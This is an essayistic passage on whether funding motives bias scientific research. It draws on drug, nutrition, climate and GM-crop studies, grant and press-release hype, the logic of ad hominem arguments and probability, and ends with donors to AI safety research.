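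*Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research*, a systematic review, weighed industry bias against white hat bias by comparing studies with and without industry ties, over the years in which scientists came to agree that sugary drinks are harmful. The industry-linked studies were much more likely to find little or no harm, so the later consensus on this subject agreed with the independent researchers' findings. A sceptic could answer that the same well-meaning people formed the consensus. That is a fair worry about nutrition, where much of the evidence comes from observing what people eat, but it would also make white hat bias almost impossible to disprove.

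*The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* (2025) argues that the field ignores bias when no company is involved, and that the same is now happening in the debate over ultra-processed food. Journals could respond by making authors declare their causes as well as their income, and some already do. Of the 173 public health journals examined in *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding*, 94% required authors to declare conflicts of interest, and 56% asked for at least one non-financial kind.

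Opponents say that people have a right to private convictions, and that nobody has clearly defined what counts. Weinkle suggests counting activities: sitting on the board of a political organisation, advising an election campaign, helping with a court brief, or testifying as a witness. This is workable because activities, unlike opinions, leave records. Her list would include people on every side, including Weinkle herself, who has testified to Congress about climate risk.

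### When companies sell the alarm

Industry sometimes gains from alarm. The firms that sold Y2K repairs did, and drug makers can too. On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. Governments bought huge quantities of vaccines and antiviral drugs, some under contracts that the declaration triggered. The disease proved much milder than planners had feared. In July 2009 the British government had published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and an official review later counted 457.

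A year after the declaration, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that makers of pandemic drugs had paid scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on those drugs. The guidance did not mention the payments. WHO had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. Some European politicians concluded that the drug industry had manufactured the scare.

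In 2011 an outside panel found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, though it criticised how WHO handled and disclosed conflicts of interest. The finding is not decisive, because WHO chose the panel. But the advisers had a stronger reason to worry than their fees. In the spring of 2009 a new virus was spreading quickly, and the first reports from Mexico suggested that it killed many of the people it infected. A later study estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide, most of them under 65. The episode shows that a company can have a financial stake in alarm and pay the people who advise on it, but it is unproven whether the payments changed the advice.

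Hurricane research has a milder version of the same stake, through firms that sell estimates of climate risk. Weinkle quotes marketing from one such firm, First Street, which says it was founded on the conviction that "climate risk is financial risk". So classifying climate studies as "industry-funded" is not very useful without also recording which findings would benefit the industry involved.

### Less control, or less searching?

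Bias toward reassurance has therefore been measured much more often than bias toward alarm. The difference may be real, because public funders have less control over results and less to gain or lose from them, or it may only reflect where researchers have looked.

There is a good case that bias depends on how much control a funder has over the research. A company that tests its own drug can choose the comparison, hold the data and decide whether to publish, and a single bad result may cost it a fortune. An agency such as the National Science Foundation spreads its money over thousands of projects, its programme officers get no bonus for frightening results, and the universities keep the data and publish what they like. If control matters most, the worst alarmist research should come from organisations that both fund and conduct studies. Several cases fit. Séralini's backers included an institute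 whose scientific council he chaired, and the claim of 14,000 American deaths from Fukushima came from an anti-nuclear group that did its own analysis. These are only anecdotes, though, and they were selected because the research was bad.

The case that researchers have neglected bias toward alarm is at least as strong. Guillemaud and colleagues wanted to test whether money from opponents of GM crops produced unfavourable results, but none of the papers in their collection had such funding. Weinkle's team had only nine papers with non-governmental funding. Diels and colleagues thought that governments and campaign groups might also favour research that served their agendas, but had no data on this.

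Nine papers would be too few to settle the question, even if they had nine different authors. Suppose 60% of hurricane papers with other funding found an effect of climate change, and money from campaign groups raised that to 76%, the same proportional increase that Cochrane found for industry-funded drug studies. A researcher would need around 130 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Weinkle and colleagues had 82 in total, so the hurricane literature could have a bias toward alarm as large as the drug industry's bias without anyone having been able to detect it yet.

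Researchers have studied oil funding almost as little. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* describes a search of about 14,000 articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding, only seven of which discussed fossil fuels. Yet the Energy Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies. One of the few measurements, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022, found that university centres with fossil-fuel funding were more supportive of natural gas than centres without it. Geoffrey Supran, who co-authored the search, now studies the industry's influence critically even though an oil company paid for the first year of his doctorate.

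Because of that money, the usual picture of government as the only funder is too simple for some areas of climate research. It also lets researchers compare studies by type of funder in energy research, which, unlike hurricane research, has reasonable numbers of public, corporate and philanthropic funders.

If public money does tilt results, the seed studies suggest looking first at the choice of question, which alone produced more than a third of the gap between company-tied and independent papers on insecticidal crops. Agencies rarely control what a scientist finds, but they do decide which questions get money. Researchers could sort climate grants by question too, and check whether agencies favour questions that usually have frightening answers.

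## Do grant proposals and press releases exaggerate?

When an agency decides which questions get money, every applicant has a reason to make their own sound important. Overselling a project is less serious than distorting data, but there is much better evidence that researchers do it. Most of that evidence comes from medicine and other fields where researchers are usually tempted to promise a cure or a breakthrough, so it also shows how they behave when they have no danger to warn about.

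### Promises the applicants didn't believe

In 2009 Britain's research councils began asking applicants to explain how their work might benefit people outside universities. Australian applicants had to make similar predictions. According to Times Higher Education, Jenn Chubb and Richard Watermeyer anonymously interviewed 50 senior academics at two research universities, one in each country, about writing these statements.

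In *Impact sensationalism*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) quote a British professor as saying, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian professor challenged them to find an academic who had never bluffed or embellished to get a grant, and said any such academic would be in trouble with the head of department. Their full paper, *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), blames this exaggeration on intense competition in higher education.

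Like the geneticists in their letters of 1957, the interviewees frankly admitted that researchers exaggerate to get money. But they were exaggerating the benefits of their work rather than a danger, and this was most pronounced in theoretical and basic research, where uses are hard to foresee. Fifty interviews at two universities also can't show how common the practice is. Some interviewees thought they were telling an imaginative story rather than a lie, and they disagreed about whether reviewers paid attention to these statements.

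Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could spot the implausible ones. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that the headlines about their study were sensational.

### A list of 139 adjectives

A larger body of research counts promotional words. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined the abstracts of 901,717 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of health research, from 1985 to 2020. They looked for adjectives whose frequency had changed, then read each one in context. They counted a word as hype if the writer could often have dropped it or used a neutral one without losing information.

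The final list had 139 hype words, of which 130 had become more common. The net increase was nearly three more of these words in an abstract of average length. In 1985, 72% of abstracts contained at least one, and by 2020, 97% did. The 2020 figure is less serious than it sounds, because the list includes "important", "first" and "scientific". Some words have also lost their force through overuse. "Novel" appeared in 36% of the abstracts in 2020, and it often probably just meant "new".

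The list includes a group of words that describe problems, such as "alarming", "devastating" and "dire". This group is the closest these studies come to a count of alarm, though several of its words, such as "elusive" and "unanswered", describe gaps in knowledge rather than dangers. But words for novelty and importance increased the most, and together account for about 45% of the net increase. NIH tells reviewers to score a project's significance and innovation, so applicants may partly be repeating the agency's own vocabulary.

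In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, the same three researchers, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), later counted these words in about 2.4 million journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded work. They found that 133 of the 139 words had become more common, with trends resembling those in the grant applications. They think promotional language in proposals partly led to its use in papers. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if scientists had adopted a livelier style in all their writing.

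### Do the words win money?

Millar and colleagues had only successful applications, so they couldn't tell whether hype helps win funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed unsuccessful ones too. It covered 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and about 3,200 that researchers at one American university had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

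Using the same list of 139 words, they found that a Danish proposal's estimated chance of funding rose from 11% to 21% as the share of promotional words increased. They allowed for factors including the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age and gender. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

Proposals with more of these words may have deserved to win. Peng and colleagues judged each Danish proposal's novelty by whether its references combined earlier work in unusual ways, and the more novel proposals did contain more promotional words. But novelty by this measure did not predict funding, so it can't explain why proposals with more promotional words won. Reviewers may have responded to the words themselves, or confident applicants with strong projects may write that way. The best test would be to have reviewers score two versions of the same proposal, one with the promotional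 words and one without. Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words with neutral ones, but they had a computer program rate the tone and did not ask reviewers to score the results.

Yang and colleagues have since run something closer to that test, with AI reviewers. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes how they rewrote the abstracts, discussions and claims of contribution in more than 500 unpublished papers without changing the methods or results. The AI reviewers' scores went up, though human reviewers may be harder to sway.

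If wording does sway human reviewers, an applicant who calls a threat dire might beat one who describes the same threat soberly, and over time agencies would fund more research on threats that sound dire. But an applicant who promises a revolutionary microscope would have the same advantage, so overall, agencies would favor big claims of any kind.

### Proposals drafted with AI

AI writing tools seem to be adding to the hype. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analysed 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. Hype words became more common in all 23 fields, and the rise sped up from 2023, when researchers began using these tools widely. In four scientific fields, abstracts with the strongest traces of AI writing contained about 30% more hype than those with the weakest. Part of that gap comes from the method, because at least one word,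 "groundbreaking", counts as both hype and a trace of AI.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that computer science now uses more hype than any other field in its data. In abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, promotional words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose far more slowly in papers from other fields on a preprint server, and the gap widened faster after 2022.

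The best evidence on AI and grants comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals to NIH and NSF from two American universities, and estimated from the wording how much of each abstract AI had written or revised. They compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, proposals with heavy AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with little. They detected no difference at NSF.

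Researchers may use AI more for safe, routine projects that would have been funded anyway, so this doesn't show that using AI won them the grants. It also doesn't show that hype did. When Qian and colleagues removed promotional words from the texts, their estimates of AI use barely changed, so they weren't mistaking hype for AI. But hype could still have helped the AI-assisted proposals.

They also found that proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to what the same agency had funded the year before. This is relevant to Curry's complaint that scientists succeed by aligning themselves with what agencies want. If an agency already favours frightening topics, AI tools might help applicants imitate its past choices, though the study didn't examine whether the favoured topics were frightening. In July 2025 NIH said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as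 the applicants' original work.

### From the paper to the newspaper

Press releases are easier to check for exaggeration than grant proposals because they can be compared with the papers they describe. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or went further in applying a study of animals, cells or simulations to people.

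| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The odds of exaggerated news were 6.5, 20 and 56 times as high when the press release exaggerated. The last figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 15 to 211. It also makes the difference sound bigger than it is, because the rates being compared, 86% and 10%, differ by a factor of only about nine. Still, all three gaps are large, which suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was already in the press releases.

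Scientists usually approve press releases about their work, so Sumner and colleagues hold scientists, rather than press officers, mostly responsible for the exaggeration. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated. The true rate of exaggeration may be higher than the table shows, because the comparison assumes the papers are accurate, and some papers overstate their findings.

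The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news is still only a correlation. Shipman, a press officer, told National Geographic that a researcher who exaggerates in a press release will probably exaggerate to reporters as well. The exaggeration in both the release and the news would then come from the researcher. Some papers may also lead everyone who reads them to make the same overstatement.

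Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more news coverage. For each of the three types of exaggeration, the exaggerated releases were about 7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one news story, but none of these differences was statistically significant. All three were in the same direction, so a small benefit is possible. Universities may still exaggerate because they expect it to bring coverage.

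### What happened when researchers edited the releases

Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices agreed to send them draft press releases, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. In the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" where the study had found only a correlation. In the second, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could establish cause. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a trivial change of wording. The press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

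Caution did not detectably reduce coverage. Releases for which the team suggested more accurate claims got coverage 55% of the time, the same as the others. Releases for which it suggested explanatory sentences got coverage 53% of the time, compared with 56% for those without the suggestion, a difference that could easily be chance.

The trial was a weaker test than it looks, because the press offices had already become more careful. Main claims matched the evidence in 82% of releases without suggestions and 91% with them. The explanatory sentences appeared in 17% of releases without the suggestion and 40% with it. If such a sentence cut a release's chance of coverage by ten percentage points, the two groups' coverage rates would have differed by only about two points, too little for the trial to detect.

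Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases as the offices issued them. Those that explained whether the study could establish cause got more coverage than those that didn't (66% against 52%). This comparison was not randomized, and press officers may have taken more trouble over stories they expected to do well. A large loss of coverage from cautious wording looks unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

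Journalists also passed on some of the caution. About 20% of news stories explained whether the study could establish cause when the press release had done so, compared with fewer than 1% when it hadn't. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated claims of cause became less common after the 2014 study. They can't show that the 2014 study was the reason, but press offices could evidently become more cautious while universities were still competing for money and attention.

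### Is climate research any different?

Nobody appears to have compared a large set of climate press releases with the papers behind them, as Sumner and colleagues did for health. Studies of the tone of environmental press releases can't show whether they exaggerate, because a gloomy release may accurately describe a gloomy paper. For abstracts, the best measurement is by Harlos and colleagues, who found that papers on marine life reported bigger effects in their abstracts than in their main text. Cunningham and colleagues found hype increasing in environmental science and geology, but also in every other field.

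In 2005 a team using volunteers' computers published a paper in *Nature* suggesting that climate sensitivity could plausibly be well above the usual range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The climate scientists at RealClimate criticised that conclusion because other data, mostly on ancient climates, counted against it. After a BBC radio programme implied that the team had deliberately misled the public, RealClimate rejected the accusation but discussed whether press releases were partly to blame for overheated coverage. This single disputed case is weak evidence of how often press releases exaggerate.

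Climate scientists compete for grants and attention like other researchers, and there is no obvious reason they would be immune to the same habits. Often the easiest way for them to make a project sound important is to stress a danger, whereas a cancer researcher can promise a treatment and a computer scientist a breakthrough. There are also rewards besides grants. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* covers more than 130,000 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and links promotional words to more citations and more readers. This fits Patrick Brown's account of shaping a paper for *Nature*.

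These studies could not have shown whether researchers distort their measurements to win money. Sumner and colleagues took each paper's findings as given, and the others counted words or asked academics about their promises. Checking the measurements requires reanalysing the data, as Russell's team and Berkeley Earth did with the temperature record. Word counts also can't show that a particular claim is exaggerated. "Unprecedented" is on the list of 139 hype words, but a climate scientist who uses it to describe a temperature may be right.

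## When does a funding motive count against a scientific claim?

Nearly everyone in these disputes stood to gain from one answer or another, so an accuser rarely has trouble finding a motive. Logic textbooks traditionally treat motives as irrelevant, and they call dismissing a claim because it serves the speaker's interests a fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem (Latin for "to the person"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

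### Taking someone's word

Courts don't follow the textbook rule. A lawyer may bring up a witness's unpaid taxes because the jury has only her word for what she saw. TRU Pressbooks' *Fallacies of relevance* contrasts her testimony with an argument, which anyone can assess without knowing who made it.

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton turned this distinction into questions about whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attacker concludes that the speaker is less credible or that the claim is false. Suppose a parent who smokes tells her child not to. The child can fairly doubt her sincerity, but if she produces evidence of diseased lungs, her habit has no bearing on that evidence.

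*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton 2014) also borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock. You see an object that looks red, then learn that a red light is shining on it. You lose your reason for thinking it is red, but you gain no reason to think it is some other colour. Similarly, learning that someone has a motive for making a claim takes away your reason to believe it on their word, without giving you a reason to think it is false.

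Scientific papers mix testimony with argument. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that speakers often ask us to accept some of their premises on their word, and that a vested interest is a good reason to doubt those premises. Readers of Séralini's rat study could check his statistics but had to trust his account of what the rats ate, so his backers' interests were relevant only to that account.

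Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that citing a motive is a fallacy. He thinks people who do it are warning others to look closely, not claiming to prove the claim false. In one of his examples, Howard Barker, a Canadian government cloud physicist, told an audience in 2005 that almost all criticism of climate predictions was "backed by people with much to lose if policies are changed". When someone asked what the audience should conclude, Barker said that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. He later agreed that he had meant his remark only as a call for careful scrutiny, but only after Hitchcock suggested this by email. Since Barker's first answer was a judgment of the critics, the example supports Hitchcock less than he thinks.

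### What a warning is worth

We can use probability to work out how much a motive should change someone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 possible dangers are real. An expert with nothing to gain warns about 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others, which makes 18 correct warnings and 8 false alarms. Because 18 of the 26 warnings are correct, someone who thought a danger was 20% likely to be real should raise that to 69% after this expert warns about it.

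The result depends only on the starting belief and on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real, a number called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The odds of a real danger start at 1 to 4, and multiplying by 9 makes them 9 to 4. The same calculation works for experts with other interests:

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning |
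|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 54% | 3% | 18 | 82% |

A strong motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, as in the third row, but it does not push belief below 20%. That would happen only if experts warned more often about imaginary dangers than about real ones, and wanting money gives them no reason to do that. Discovering a motive can still lower someone's belief. A person who had trusted the warning and reached 69% should drop to 27% on learning that this expert often gives false alarms. The drop only removes belief that the warning had added, so anyone who thinks the danger is less likely than 20% needs other evidence.

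The last row shows testimony against interest. This expert keeps quiet about nearly half the real dangers but almost never raises a false alarm, so their warnings are the most convincing of all. Berkeley Earth, which received Koch money, is a mild case. Apparent sacrifices can also mislead, because some, like Patrick Brown's confession about his wildfire paper, do the speaker little harm.

These percentages are invented, and a critic who uses the second row needs evidence beyond the motive that false warnings are common. Researchers who have measured sponsorship bias, as in drug trials, have mostly found it moderate, which justifies giving a sponsored claim less weight but not dismissing it.

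### What open data leaves out

When outsiders can redo the work, they no longer have to take the researcher's word for it. Russell's check of CRU's temperature record would have given the same result whether or not CRU's scientists depended on grants. Publishing data is therefore a good answer to an accusation about money, but only for work the researchers did and published.

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, enough to raise a reader's belief that the danger is real from 20% to 80%. Now suppose the laboratory ran ten such studies and published only one, which was positive. Even if the danger were imaginary, at least one of the ten would have a 40% chance of coming out positive. The ratio falls to about 2.5, and belief should rise only to 38%. An auditor could reproduce the published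 study's calculations exactly without learning about the other nine. Requiring researchers to register studies in advance helps because other people then know how many results to expect.

Assumptions are easier to check than missing studies because they are usually stated openly, as the assumptions about coal use in RCP8.5 were. The choice of research question is harder to criticise because it can't be judged from any single paper.

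### Which expert to believe

Most people can't check the data even when it is public. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how they can choose between two specialists who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the specialists' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. When there is no other evidence, he thinks it is right to trust a specialist who has no clear reason to mislead over one who does.

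His evidence that interests matter is a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Since 95% of the company-sponsored reports had no unfavourable conclusion, the lack of one is not very informative. The gap doesn't prove distortion, though, because companies may mainly sponsor studies of their better drugs.

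Goldman also anticipates the alarmism charge almost exactly, suggesting that a whole field might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding and that outsiders would struggle to detect this. Counting the experts who agree would not help much if they all shared the bias. Ten experts who each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and who made their mistakes independently, would together raise belief from 20% to 94%. If nine of them merely repeated the first, belief would rise only to 27%. Scientists with the same funder probably fall somewhere in between, depending on whether they collect their own data and criticise each other's work.

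Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's rule about followers does not always hold, because a follower can add some evidence, for instance by having chosen carefully whom to follow. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero raises the more practical problem that all the experts may have interests, or that we may not know which ones do. Most of the disputes over radiation and weedkiller are like this. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues that outsiders should stop trying to judge such disagreements.

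Goldman prefers to judge experts by their track records, which partly avoids these difficulties. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust, whoever funds the work. By this standard, climate modellers have done fairly well since 1970, and the consultants who forecast Y2K failures did badly. Track records are little help with a danger that nobody has yet had time to observe.

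### When is a study biased?

Scientists can't keep values out of their work entirely. A toxicologist has to decide how much evidence to demand before calling a chemical harmful. Demanding more evidence avoids false alarms but misses more real dangers, and the right balance depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. A company that demands a lot of evidence could say it is only making a different choice.

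The philosopher Torsten Wilholt nevertheless thinks some research is plainly defective because of what somebody wanted it to find. His *Bias and values in scientific research* argues that scientists can rely on each other's results only if they share conventions about methods, including how much risk of error to accept. He considers research biased when someone breaks those conventions to make a preferred result more likely. The bisphenol A studies that used rats with a poor response to oestrogen are a plausible example. On this view, an accuser has to identify a broken convention as well as a motive.

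But sometimes the convention itself is misleading. For years, calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was normal practice in climate research, so the scientists who did it broke no rule. Wilholt could call them mistaken rather than biased, which may be fair to them, but readers would still get an exaggerated picture. A rich enough funder might also influence which methods become standard.

Sikorski (2024) objects on different grounds, defending the older ideal that moral and political values should play no part in judging evidence. He argues that anyone who abandons this ideal must also accept some bias toward funders as legitimate. Wilholt can reply that breaking a shared rule misleads colleagues whatever the values behind it, but this reply works only where a rule exists.

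### Honest scientists, skewed science

A funder can also bias a field in which every researcher follows the rules. In the 1970s, researchers began testing drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede heart attacks. Some measured whether the drugs prevented deaths, while others measured only whether the heartbeat became regular. According to Zócalo Public Square, drug companies gave the second group much more money, so it produced many more papers. In 1989, a large American trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

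The philosophers Holman and Bruner used this history and a mathematical model to show that company money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that the system rewards success. They warn that adding independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with other restrictions, probably because agencies reward productive scientists and the companies have already made the scientists they favour productive.

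Holman and Kevin Elliott reviewed the wider debate in *The promise and perils of industry‐funded science* (2018). In *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, Bravo and Elliott distinguish three levels at which company money can have influence, namely the individual study, the literature, and science as a whole. The distinction helps in judging accusations, because the honesty of one study is little evidence of which other studies went unfunded.

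The same process could produce alarm. A foundation that wants to cut emissions might fund groups whose methods tend to find large effects of climate change, without asking anyone to alter a result. The model shows only that this can happen, not that it has. The process works only if the funder prefers a particular answer and can tell which methods are likely to give it. Those conditions fit a drug company well, a committed foundation fairly well and a public research agency much less well.

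### Critics who do harm

Critics of accepted science have motives too. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent holds science back. They consider dissent harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would have severe consequences, the critics' research breaks established standards, the research accepts risks to the public to spare producers, and the risks to the public and to producers fall largely on different people.

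*Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, which they wrote with Ian James Kidd, adds that such criticism can encourage bad intellectual habits in people exposed to it. CRU's secrecy might be an example, though its critics were not solely to blame.

The third condition makes this account one-sided. Séralini's study challenged an accepted view, used too few rats and was heavily publicized, but it would not count as harmful dissent because the harm from a false alarm fell largely on the maize's producer. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* offers a better test. It argues that a hidden agenda and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful, and that the damage comes from skewed research combined with effective publicity. This test applies equally to people who exaggerate a danger and people who deny one.

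Any such label can also silence useful critics. The people who objected to RCP8.5 were largely right, though they were challenging common practice and some had political allies with an obvious interest in weaker climate policy. They would escape the label under Biddle and Leuschner's second condition, because they broke no research standards, but only if whoever applied it checked their work first.

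### Questions for the accuser

To be useful, an accusation of funding bias must predict which way the results will lean. Y2K consultants had a reason to forecast too many failures, and they did. The accusation is vaguer in climate science, where researchers could attract money by expressing either certainty or doubt. If an accuser would blame funding whether a result was confident or cautious, funding doesn't explain the result.

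The argument can also be applied to the person making it. Barker's complaint about critics of climate predictions is nearly the same as Lindzen's about climate scientists, with the parties exchanged. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) points out how easily people switch between distrusting those with most at stake and crediting them with special insight, depending on whose side they are on. Fair treatment means measuring every interest by the same standard, without assuming that all are equally strong. This takes some effort because, as Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, personal attacks can keep influencing listeners even after they recognise that the attacks are irrelevant.

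The funder's control over the work often matters more than the size of the grant. Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019) describes a junior academic whose supervisor had signed a company contract restricting what she could publish. If a sponsor can suppress unwelcome findings, the public will hear the welcome ones whether or not they are true (see the third row of the table).

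The most informative question is whether anyone with the opposite interest has checked the claim. The French state's feeding trial of GM maize and the partly industry-funded study of nuclear workers were both such checks. Suppose an expert who gains from alarm has raised belief in a danger to 27%. If someone who loses by warning then investigates independently and gives the same warning, belief rises to 87%. If the second investigator reports no danger, belief falls only to 15%, because people who lose by warning often stay quiet about real dangers.

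## How does the funding of AI safety research differ from that of climate science?

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now faces the same accusation of paid alarmism. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into passing rules that would hurt start-ups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks has also blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", which, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), includes former Biden officials.

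On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and suggested that the people asking for limits on AI had also warned about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

That question weakens Sacks's argument, because the same rules can't both bankrupt a company and protect it from competitors. If the rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, their executives are warning against their own interests, which makes the warnings more believable. The warnings deserve more suspicion if the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors.

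Other critics think company money makes research too reassuring. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies bury unwelcome findings and choose methods that favour their products. Their best examples come from social media. Meta used a lenient test of statistical significance in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. Its researchers also collaborated on a study of possible harm to the 2020 election, which used a strict test. That study found that leaving Facebook cut votes for Trump by 2.6%, a result that failed the strict test but would have passed the lenient one. The problem is the lenient test, since a strict one is good practice in a study with many outcomes.

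### Who pays

The fullest public list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, itself a small funding platform, warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion | mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
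| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | mostly donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Nine others | about $62 million | about $338 million | various |

These add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is about three-quarters of what the US government's coordinated climate research programme cost in 2011, not adjusted for inflation.

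Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives lower figures for a narrower set of AI grants: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI companies also pay their own safety researchers, which Manifund doesn't count, and support outside ones. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the risks of AI overblown.

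Government grants are small compared with these sums. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI do what people intend. The fund isn't purely public money, since its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million.

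### Compared with climate science

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54% of the expected total for 2026. Thirteen US agencies and other governments fund climate research, so Butos and McQuade's term for a dominant funder, "Big Player", fits Coefficient at least as well as it fits any climate agency.

Some groups depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, according to Epoch's *Funders* page. Other groups have several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient among the safety laboratory's main supporters. Coefficient is itself becoming less dependent on one couple, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from other donors more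 than doubled in 2025.

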